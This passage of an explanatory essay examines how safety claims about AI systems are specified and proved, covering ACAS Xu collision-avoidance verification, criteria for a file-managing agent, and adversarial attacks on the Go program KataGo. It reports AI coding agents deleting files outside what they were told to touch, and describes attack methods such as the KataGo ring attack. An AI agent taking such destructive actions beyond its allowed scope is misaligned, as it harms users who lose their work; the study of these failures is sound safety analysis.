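| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −180° to 180° |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −180° to 180° |
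| v_own | own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | five possibilities |

The last two inputs select one of 5 × 9 = 45 networks, and the other five go into that network. Each network has 300 ReLU units and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and right turns at 1.5° per second, and strong left and right turns at 3° per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

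The choice of variables determines which situations count as the same state. An intruder flying straight and one that has just begun to turn can have the same seven values, and the system then gives the same advice for both.

Researchers often narrow the ranges a claim covers to make the analysis feasible. Christensen and colleagues study HCAS, a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu in which both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second and are at most 56,000 feet apart. The standards for the full system cover speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, and require it to track head-on intruders from about 85,000 feet. HCAS has 53,792 grid points per network. Covering the full ranges with similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion grid points.

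### Turning when the intruder is dead ahead

In *Reluplex* (2017), the paper whose NP-completeness proof Sälzer and Lange later repaired, Katz and colleagues checked ten open-loop properties of the 45 networks. The third says that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Its exact conditions are:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4° of straight ahead
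- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, so the intruder is flying almost directly towards the aircraft
- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 feet per second.

Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 networks in nearly eight hours of computing. They left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and τ is 60 seconds or more, presumably because no turn is needed yet. Verification tools have improved greatly since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still used the ten properties as a benchmark of 186 tasks, but allowed only 116 seconds per task.

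The property doesn't require the turn to keep the aircraft apart, and the turn comes too late to do so. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. If the two are at the same altitude, they pass within 200 feet of each other from every state the property covers, whatever the network outputs, so all 42 proofs can be correct without preventing any of these near-collisions.

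### The claim about a whole encounter

Bak and Tran instead examined the closed-loop claim, which is that aircraft that begin an encounter more than 60,760 feet apart never have a near mid-air collision. A near mid-air collision occurs when the horizontal distance between the aircraft drops below 500 feet while τ is 0.

The claim must specify how the aircraft move, and Bak and Tran chose favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The aircraft using the system also flies at a constant speed, and it follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The sensors are perfect, and the system issues a new advisory every second. Either the two aircraft stay at the same altitude, or τ decreases steadily to 0. Each environment is therefore a single encounter, whose starting positions, headings, speeds and vertical motion determine every input the system receives.

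These rules keep E small, so a proof would cover only well-behaved encounters. But a counterexample would also refute the claim for any wider class that includes such encounters, as every realistic class does.

Bak and Tran's method searches backwards from the collision:

1. Cover the collision states with small boxes. Each box holds a range of positions, headings and speeds, together with the last advisory.
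2. For each box, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier if that advisory was in force. A steady turn has an exact formula, so the result is exact.
3. Divide this earlier set into cells and run the networks at the centre of each cell. Keep the cells where a network outputs the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat from the remaining cells. If one of them lies more than 60,760 feet out, an encounter leads from there to the collision. If no cells remain, nothing leads to that box.

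The collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so covering it takes far fewer boxes than covering every starting position ten nautical miles out.

Step 3 only runs the networks, and only at a finite number of points, so the method works for networks of any size or design. But its results apply to a system whose code rounds every state to the centre of its cell before running a network. Bak and Tran call this state quantisation. The quantised system has the same weights as the original but different code, so it counts as a different system.

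### Collisions in the original system

Bak and Tran started with cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°. The collision states then fill

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 boxes,

where the factors count positions, own speeds, intruder speeds, headings, previous advisories and the two kinds of vertical motion. The search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without any rounding, the collisions still occurred.

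In one encounter, the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. Based on the starting positions that Bak and Tran list, the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. But when the intruder is still 54,500 feet away, the system starts advising right turns, which bring the aircraft back into the intruder's path. About a minute after the start, the two are 254 feet apart.

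In a second encounter, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft flies at only 140 feet per second and the distance between the two still falls to 309 feet. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can start earlier, although this would probably require retraining the networks.

Another failure seems to come from how the angle θ is represented. In a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second, θ passes from −180° to 180° shortly before the collision. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the input range, and the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect the same break in the angle made their own networks less accurate, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine,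 which change smoothly across it.

Random simulation found some failures, but not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, in batches of 1.5 million, and each batch contained about 17 collisions. Nearly all involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. The slowest intruder in any of these collisions flew at 928 feet per second, compared with 390 in the encounter that the backward search found. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so a single batch of 1.5 million encounters would have had roughly a 93% chance of containing none, even though the system can fail.

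### Safe above 1,000 feet per second

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft, so Bak and Tran restricted v_own to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and left the intruder's speed range unchanged. With cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5°, the search covered 3.7 million boxes in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proves the quantised system safe at those speeds, under the favourable rules.

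The next band down, from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, was unsafe. After refining the cells, Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second, with τ starting at 75 seconds. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when τ reaches 0, only 1.5 feet closer than the rule allows.

The standards for the full system stop at about 1,013 feet per second, so they include only a small part of the safe band. A developer could not fix the problem by telling operators to stay inside this proved domain, because hardly any permitted flight is inside it.

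Bak and Tran also divide time into one-second steps and check for collisions only at each step. But two aircraft can close at up to 2,400 feet per second, and the collision zone is 1,000 feet wide. A pair could be 1,500 feet apart at one check, pass through the zone, and be 900 feet apart on the other side by the next check. The proof also covers the same encounter started a fraction of a second earlier, which might put a check inside the zone, but the system may then advise different turns. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

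### What rounding can hide or invent

Suppose a network advises the wrong turn only when the intruder's distance lies in a strip 40 feet wide. If the cells are 250 feet wide and the strip lies near the edge of one, the rounded input never falls in the strip, so the quantised system is safe even though the original is not. If the strip covers the centre of a cell, the quantised system turns the wrong way throughout that cell and may collide in encounters that the original handles correctly.

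Replaying each collision in the original system exposes the false failures. If a replay is safe, Bak and Tran make the cells smaller and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a safe quantised system or with a real collision in the original. Hidden failures are harder to deal with, because a quantised system can pass while the original still fails. Bak and Tran say that the quantised system's safety does not carry over to the original.

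A developer can close this gap by deploying the quantised system itself. Christensen and colleagues do something similar for HCAS, pairing each network with a small table that stores the right answer for every grid point the network gets wrong. The combination matches the original table of advice at all 53,792 points. In use, the code rounds each state to the nearest grid point. If the 41 values for each angle are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can shift an intruder 50,000 feet away by about 3,900 feet sideways. The original table-based system interpolates between its grid points, so the two systems can give different advice between those points.

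Other methods avoid hidden failures by calculating every output a network could give within a cell and treating them all as possible. These methods can still report failures that can't happen, since they may combine outputs that never occur together. Bak and Tran describe one such analysis, which proved HCAS safe with the aircraft at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. It used 74 million cells and took 227 processor hours. At the same two speeds, their own method proved a quantised version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. The networks that fail over the full range of speeds can therefore pass at a single pair of speeds, at least when quantised.

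This also explains how studies of the same networks can reach opposite conclusions. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proposed a closed-loop benchmark for the five networks that handle aircraft at equal altitude in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023). Their tools proved the aircraft safe in every scenario they proposed, allowing for some uncertainty about its starting position. Those scenarios cover a much smaller set of encounters than Bak and Tran searched.

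### Intruders that manoeuvre

Letting the intruder turn or climb makes the claim more realistic but harder to satisfy. If there is no limit on how it manoeuvres, the claim is again impossible to satisfy. Bak and Tran point out that the system is clearly unsafe against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision.

A developer can limit how the intruder moves, as a middle option between assuming that it flies straight and allowing it unlimited pursuit. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives an example in which the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to 3 m/s² in either direction, and the two aircraft must be 500 metres apart vertically when they meet. An intruder that starts in level flight can be up to 150 metres above or below its original altitude after 10 seconds, and up to 600 metres after 20. A proof has to cover every altitude in that range. The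 example also defines a smaller class of "compliant" intruders, which never accelerate upwards if they start below the aircraft, or downwards if they start above it. This rules out the accelerations most likely to cause a collision, but the system then has to determine from its sensors whether an intruder is compliant.

How the aircraft moves is also a modelling choice. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) provide closed-loop versions of the ACAS Xu problem under several sets of assumptions, including one in which the aircraft moves like an F-16 fighter rather than along idealised curves.

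### How long the claim lasts

Many closed-loop tools calculate forwards for a fixed time, often only a few seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that this is often too short for real use, since a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. Bak and Tran's search has no fixed time limit because it continues until no earlier states remain, but it covers only one encounter with one intruder.

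Teuber and colleagues obtain a guarantee for unlimited time by combining an open-loop check with induction, much as Sirman and colleagues did for vancomycin. They start from an earlier proof that uses a set of acceptable advisories for each state. It shows that a controller that starts in a certain region and always picks an acceptable advisory never collides or leaves the region. They then need to check that the network picks an acceptable advisory in every state of that region. If it does, the earlier proof applies to the network at every later step.

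Teuber and colleagues applied this to VCAS, a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The check covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below the pilot's aircraft, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second for the pilot's aircraft, and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. VCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory, and they examined eight of these networks. The two that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failing states. In one failure, the network that follows an advisory to climb advises the pilot to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

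The verdict for "do not climb" depended on exact calculation. Teuber and colleagues first approximated the curved boundaries of the acceptable region with straight pieces, which produced apparent counterexamples, but an exact check showed that none was real. Even the two safe verdicts are limited, because the analysis leaves out every case in which the network outputs "clear of conflict".

The safe verdicts also apply only when the intruder flies level. Teuber and colleagues ran a non-exhaustive search of cases with climbing and descending intruders and found counterexamples even for the two networks judged safe for level flight.

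## Writing the safety criterion

The wording of the safety property P determines how much of the world a proof has to describe. For a software agent that manages a user's files, the system f consists of a language model and a harness, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) defines as the program that carries out the model's commands. The environment consists of the user, the disk, the other programs on the computer and any online services that store the user's files.

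The developer might write any of these criteria:

- Criterion 1, the folder rule: the agent never issues a delete command outside one folder, called Drafts.
- Criterion 2, the only-copy rule: the agent never deletes the only copy of a file.
- Criterion 3, the no-loss rule: the agent never causes the user a loss.

The folder rule is an output criterion because it sets a condition on what the system outputs. The only-copy rule is a state criterion because it depends on the state of the user's files before and after each action. The no-loss rule is a consequence criterion because it concerns how the agent's actions affect someone.

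### The folder rule

Suppose the rule only restricts the text of delete commands. The path in each command, such as Drafts/letter.txt, has to begin with "Drafts/". The state space then only needs to include the command. If the harness checks each path and refuses any that don't begin with "Drafts/", the proof is easy. It only has to analyze a few lines of code, and it covers every command the model could produce.

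The path Drafts/../Taxes/2025.pdf also begins with "Drafts/", but ".." means "go up one folder", so it leads to the tax folder. The harness can work that out from the text alone, but some other redirections depend on the state of the computer. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Cross (2026) reported in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the agent was told to modify only a test copy, but misread where the folder ended because of a directory junction, a Windows folder entry that redirects to another folder.

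Variables cause the same problem. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explaining why GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in several cases. The model had tried to point the variable $HOME, which normally refers to the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

A rule about which folder the files are actually in is therefore a state criterion. Its state space has to include every link and variable that affects what a path refers to, and the proof has to assume that no other program changes them between the check and the deletion. A proof is still conceivable because the operating system has all this information.

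Both versions allow damage done without a delete command. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes an agent that failed to create a folder but tried to move the user's files into it anyway. The moves overwrote all but one file. This probably happened because a move command treats the name of a missing folder as a new file name, so each file took that name and replaced the one before it.

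Real rule sets have similar gaps. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system that makes agents obey formal rules, includes the rule "Do not delete common data files". Its formula forbids delete_file commands on paths ending in .json, .xml or certain other extensions. An agent could rename data.json to data.old and then delete it without breaking this formula. The formula also doesn't cover deletion through the terminal, for which *Soteria* has a separate rule. Another rule is that the agent must list the directory before moving files, but its formula requires only that some listing came before the move, so listing any directory once would satisfy it for every later move. The rule about reading a Word document before editing it does require the path read to match the path edited.

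### The only-copy rule

A state criterion may check only a few facts. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to delete drafts more than 30 days old. The harness permits a deletion only if the file exists, is over 30 days old, belongs to the user and lies in a permitted area. It allows the agent to delete a 52-day-old meeting note and blocks it from deleting a design document that belongs to the user's team. The state space contains four facts about each file but not whether the file is a draft, so the condition would also let the agent delete a finished report from last year.

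The only-copy rule takes much more to specify. Let n(x) be the number of places that hold the contents x. The rule requires that if n(x) is at least 1 before the agent acts, it is at least 1 afterwards. The state space must include the contents of every place that counts as holding a copy, and the developer has to decide what counts.

If a copy must match exactly, saving an edited letter destroys the only copy of the old version, so the agent may not edit anything unless it keeps earlier versions. This strict reading would also forbid the overwriting in the Gemini case.

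Applying the only-copy rule also requires deciding whether backups count as copies. In November 2026 Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported. The professor recovered them through Dropbox, an online storage service. Cross adds that recovery was possible only because Claude couldn't reach Dropbox's version history. Claude obeyed the rule only if that history counts as a copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which an agent wiped a finished season from a production server and erased months of work.

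One could conceivably prove the only-copy rule if the harness makes a second copy, reads it back and compares it with the original before each deletion. Induction then extends the result to any number of deletions. But the proof also needs assumptions about other programs, which could delete the remaining copy. If two programs each find two copies and each deletes a different one, no copy is left even though both checks were correct. A service that synchronises folders may also repeat the agent's deletion online, removing the copy the agent was relying on.

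The rule still allows plenty of harm. The remaining copy may be on a disk that fails the next day or in a folder the user never finds. The agent could also email a private file to a stranger without breaking the rule, because doing so only adds a copy.

### The no-loss rule

To say that the agent causes a loss, one has to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Let V(e, f) be how well things go for the user in environment e with the agent f, and V(e, idle) how well they go with an agent that does nothing. The rule becomes

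V(e, f) ≥ V(e, idle) for every e in E.

The state space has to include everything that V depends on, which could be nearly anything in the user's life. Suppose the agent deletes an old draft of a contract. Two years later, a court case depends on when the user wrote a particular clause, and the draft would have shown the date. A wide class E contains an environment like this for every file, so any agent that ever deletes a file breaks the rule, and the only agents that satisfy it are close to idle.

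Using a different baseline, such as a careful human assistant, doesn't help. Keeping the draft can also cause a loss relative to that baseline, for example if the other side in the case obtains it, so neither choice is safe in every environment.

A proof becomes conceivable if the developer lists the losses that count, such as destroyed contents, disclosed files and charges above ten dollars. Each item is then a separate state criterion, but a system can meet all of them and still cause a loss that isn't on the list.

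### Always, within T steps, with probability at most p

A criterion also needs a time frame. "Always" means that the bad event does not happen at any step of any run, however long. Developers usually write such conditions in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the dominant language for specifying language-model agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a related language, Agent-C, with terms such as "before" and "after" for rules about the order of actions. Checking these rules requires a state space that records what the agent has already done.

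"Within T steps" can limit how long a guarantee lasts, as in "no file's only copy disappears during the first 1,000 steps". It can also set a deadline, as in "the agent restores a wrongly deleted file within 10 steps". A file still missing 10 steps after the wrongful deletion would disprove this second claim. Without the deadline, no finite run could disprove it, because the agent might still restore the file later.

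A deadline measured in steps can be misleading when a person has to react. By Cross's count, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second, so a user who took one minute to stop it would have lost about 28,000 files.

"With probability at most p" is incomplete until the developer says what p applies to. Suppose each deletion destroys an only copy with probability at most one in a million. An agent that deletes 100 files a day makes 36,500 deletions a year, so its probability of destroying at least one only copy that year is at most 3.65%. With a million users, the same bound allows an average of up to 36,500 destroyed files a year. Großmann uses the way such risks add up to argue that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. A bound over an agent's unlimited lifetime is stricter, because the probability that any of its deletions ever destroys an only copy must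 be at most p.

Some safety criteria can hold with certainty for language-model agents, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* argues that safety is a matter of probability for them because they choose their words partly at random. The developer can treat the random numbers as part of the input x, so that "for every x" covers every possible draw. The path check lets the developer prove the text version of the folder rule this way. Without such a check, ordinary sampling usually gives some chance to every possible next word, including the words of a forbidden command, so the most that could hold is a bound on the probability of that command.

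### An agent that does nothing

An agent that never acts satisfies the folder rule and the only-copy rule. It also satisfies the no-loss rule if it is compared with an idle agent. Logicians call this vacuous truth. For example, "every delete command stays inside Drafts" is true when there are no delete commands. The list of zero doses that kept vancomycin below its limit was safe for the same reason.

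In the compliance proof for Agent-C, if the system gives up on an action and reports an error, the result complies because the rules don't mention the tool that reports errors. An agent that reported an error at every step would therefore comply too.

The developer has to state a usefulness condition as well as a safety criterion. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses the standard terms "safety requirements", which are that bad things don't happen, and "liveness requirements", which are that good things eventually happen. For the file agent, a usefulness condition might be "If the user asks the agent to delete a file in Drafts that has a second copy, and the disk is working, the agent deletes it within 10 steps."

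The words "that has a second copy" prevent a contradiction. If the agent had to delete every file on request, a user could ask it to delete the only copy of a file, and no system could satisfy both conditions. An overly strict rule also makes the agent less useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that restricting an agent to certain files can block legitimate commands that need others, and doesn't prevent misuse of the files it can reach.

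An agent's usefulness often doesn't need a proof. Ordinary tests are usually enough, because users soon notice when an agent fails to tidy their files, and a missed deletion does little harm.

A claim is also vacuous if E, the class of environments, is empty. This happens when the developer's assumptions about the environment contradict one another, because then no environment meets them all and any property holds "in every environment of the class". Describing one concrete environment that meets all the assumptions rules this out.

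### The database server

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that formal proof works on fully specified rules and that we rarely have such rules for the real world. A reader commenting on the essay added an example that involves only software. It is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the program might also send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered fault in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Proving that it never does so would require a description of that server and of every other system the program's outputs might reach.

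The file agent could cause harm in the same way. Suppose it renames a file using an accented letter, and an old backup program crashes whenever it reads one. The backups stop, nobody notices, and the user loses everything when the disk fails months later. The agent has deleted nothing, so it has obeyed the folder rule and the only-copy rule.

A proof that took the backup program's code into account would cover its faults, including any that nobody had noticed. The real obstacle is that proving the agent "causes no harm" requires the code of every program within its reach and a description of everything those programs can affect. The developer could forbid the agent to affect anything, but the agent would then be useless. The comment adds that biology is much harder than software, because nobody has an exact description of a human body to reason from.

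This argument seems right about the no-loss rule, but it doesn't apply to the text version of the folder rule, which can be checked without knowing anything about other programs.

### Narrower criteria

Defenders of provable safety replied in the same discussion that they want guarantees for specific rules, each aimed at an identifiable hazard. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approving body. The proof would cover the signature check, and people would decide which sequences are safe. They might approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, but the machine would not make an unapproved one.

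Some proposals sound broader. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building powerful AI that provably satisfies requirements that humans specify, and calls this the only path that guarantees control. The database example is probably a fatal objection if one of those requirements is "causes no harm", but it doesn't apply to a requirement such as a signature check.

The same is true of an objection that *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises to the guaranteed safe AI framework. The framework combines a safety criterion with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The objection is that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. The text version of the folder rule hardly needs a world model. The only-copy rule needs a model of a few storage devices and services,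 and the no-loss rule needs a model of almost everything.

The file incidents suggest that narrow rules would prevent real damage. A folder rule that resolved links and variables would have stopped Claude Code from deleting files outside the test copy and GPT-5.6 from deleting the home folder. The strict only-copy rule would have stopped Gemini from overwriting files, and neither rule requires a definition of harm.

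A narrow rule is useful only if obeying it reduces the hazard. The ACAS Xu networks provably advised a turn when an intruder was dead ahead, but the turn came too late to avoid it.

### Targets that change or are contested

Großmann's objection concerns an earlier step, the choice of target. If a system should do what people intend, "intend" could refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Suppose a user tells the agent to clear out old drafts and later wants one back. The agent followed the instruction and achieved the goal of a tidy folder, but the user doesn't endorse the outcome. Unless someone fixes the meaning in advance, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and the criterion becomes untestable. Großmann's own example is an AI system that invents the transformer in 2000. If transformers later caused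 severe harm, the invention would fail a criterion based on eventual consequences, even though it looked reasonable at the time.

Values also differ between people and change over time, and AI systems may help change them, which Großmann calls performative target shift. But a universal claim assumes that P stays fixed while e varies. If P is "the user is content with what the agent kept", an agent could satisfy it by getting the user used to losing drafts.

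One response is to choose the principles through a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but points out that someone then has to define "fair". Even small tasks can require contested judgements. Researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a language model's word associations had to decide that linking "receptionist" with "female" was a stereotype and linking "queen" with "female" was not.

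Großmann accepts, however, that developers can specify some narrow targets explicitly, such as limiting an agent to approved actions, and can meet them under restricted conditions. This is enough for many safety criteria. For example, two people who disagree about which drafts to keep can still agree on whether the agent deleted something outside Drafts.

Someone still has to choose the folder, and a proof can't show that the choice was wise. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* says that a proof can close the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. It predicts that specifications of human morality will fail under optimisation, because a capable system would exploit whatever they leave out. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* acknowledges that its system will enforce a badly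 written rule as faithfully as a good one. If the user moves the family photos into Drafts, the folder rule allows the agent to delete them.

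## Including an adversary who chooses the inputs

An adversary can search for the one input that makes a system fail, so a developer has to decide which adversaries a safety claim covers. A threat model specifies what an adversary knows, what it can change and what resources it has. In the claim "for every e in E and every x in X(e), P(f, e, x) holds", the adversary picks x, and the threat model determines which inputs X(e) contains.

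A sound proof over X(e) covers every adversary confined to inputs in that set, even one who has read the weights, owns a data centre and is far cleverer than the developer. The threat model for a universal claim therefore only needs to specify what the adversary may change, while weaker claims also depend on the adversary's knowledge and budget.

An adversary may also adapt, choosing each input after seeing the system's last output. If the system is deterministic, the proof still holds, because it already covers every stream of inputs the adversary could produce. A proof that only bounds the probability of failure gives less protection against repeated attempts. If a hostile message works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

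### What the adversary may send

The narrowest common choice of X(e) allows small changes to a given input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank whose classifier approves or rejects loan applications. An adversary might be able to change the last few digits of the requested amount. X(e) then contains every application within some distance ε of the original, and the property requires the decision to be the same for all of them. This criterion is easy to write because it doesn't require knowing which decision is right.

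Each such proof covers the neighbourhood of one application. The property can't hold around every possible application unless the bank always makes the same decision. Otherwise, the decision must change at some boundary between an approved application and a rejected one, and two applications on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. The developer can leave out applications near the boundary, or let the classifier answer "don't know" there.

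A much wider set of inputs contains every legal move or message. For a chatbot, this means any text that fits in the context window, and for a program that plays the board game Go, any sequence of legal moves by the opponent. An attacker can't send an input outside this set without breaking into the computer. But the set is enormous (Go has about 10^172 possible positions), and the property to be proved must be chosen more carefully. No program can satisfy "wins every game" if the rules exclude ties, because when two copies of it play each other, one loses. Some program could instead satisfy "never loses from a position in which perfect play would win".

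The last option is to include only the inputs that an attacker could find within a fixed limit, such as 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. A safety claim about this set can be true even if the same claim about all legal inputs is false. But nobody can list these inputs, and the set grows whenever someone invents a better search method.

### Bad inputs that exist but are hard to find

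Whether a bad input exists depends only on the system, but whether finding one takes a lot of compute also depends on the attackers. The second claim is surprisingly difficult to make precise for a single fixed system. If a bad input x exists, then a program with x written into it can print x using very little compute. The statement "no program that uses little compute outputs a bad input" is therefore false, even though nobody may know which program does so.

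Cryptographers avoid this problem by making a random choice, such as a secret key, after the attacker's program is fixed, so a program with one answer written into it is almost always wrong. A developer with one trained network usually has no such key, so a claim about how hard it is to find a bad input becomes a claim about which search methods people know. That claim can also quickly stop being true, because once somebody publishes a bad input, the next attacker can use it without searching.

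### Beating KataGo with bad moves

Go is a clean test of how much the two statements differ in practice. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The rules are exact, the opponent can only make legal moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any person.

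*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure then looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

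The threat model let the attackers run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. They trained a second network against a frozen copy of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They started with older versions that searched little and moved on to stronger ones as the attacking network improved.

The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. KataGo passed when it appeared to dominate the board, and the attacking network ended the game by passing too. KataGo lost because the scoring rules it was set to use gave it no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stones. Wang and colleagues then added code that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained another attack.

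The attacking network got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to save it in time. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a clearly superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo searched heavily, using ten million visits per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacking network loses to amateurs, so it didn't win by being better at Go. Human experts learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues had reasoned beforehand that KataGo must have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play for Go. They thought these might be very hard to find, since self-play tends to remove the easy ones. The ring took fairly little effort to find, and anyone could then reuse it.

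### Three attempts to repair it

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. Each defence produced a new system with different weights, so they trained new attacks against each one.

KataGo's developer had already tried to defend against the ring attack by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of it. The repaired program never lost to the original attacking network. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that network further against the repaired program, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with only a slight change in strategy. The extra training took 8% of the computation used for the defence. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions.

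For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. The final version beat all the earlier attackers but lost 81% of games to a new attacker trained with under 5% as much computation. It also seems to be weaker at ordinary play, since the undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The ring attack worked against the transformer too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the vulnerability and suspect that self-play training is.

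How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on how much the defender searches, as their results show:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training computation, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
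| Attack positions, December 2023 version | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | new ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

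The 467% is explained by the transformer's relatively little training, so it doesn't show that the attack took little compute. More search did help the nine-round version a good deal. The project's web page, *Iterated adversarial training*, reports that the 81% attack won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits, and that another attack's win rate fell from 91.5% to 5%. The second attack began with several passes, and changing one KataGo setting would have defeated it, though the page adds that training against the new setting would probably have produced a different attack.

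A fall from 81% to 4% would please a developer who only wants to make attacks rarer, but a single loss from a winning position disproves the universal claim.

### What "robust" could mean for a Go program

Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness. Under one of them, a program is human-robust if no person of ordinary skill could take over at any point in its games and consistently, deliberately get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't need to foresee the program's mistakes. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can see that the stones inside the ring need capturing and almost always captures them in time.

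The definition applies only to a stated class of opponents. Tseng and colleagues justify this limit by imagining an opponent that plays unbeatably against the program but resigns as soon as it detects a human. A human would always do better by taking over from the program, so no practical program could be human-robust in every environment.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the defender. It quantifies how hard bad inputs are to find. But Tseng and colleagues point out that measurements can only establish upper bounds. Each successful attack provides one, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound, because nobody can try every way of training an attacker. For an even chance of winning, the computation needed is never more than was used to train the defender,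 because a copy of the defender wins half its games against the original. If the attacker can read the defender's weights, making the copy requires no training.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. More search helps the nine-round program a lot against the attack whose win rate fell from 81% to 4%, and much less against the one that still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

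### Later evidence from games

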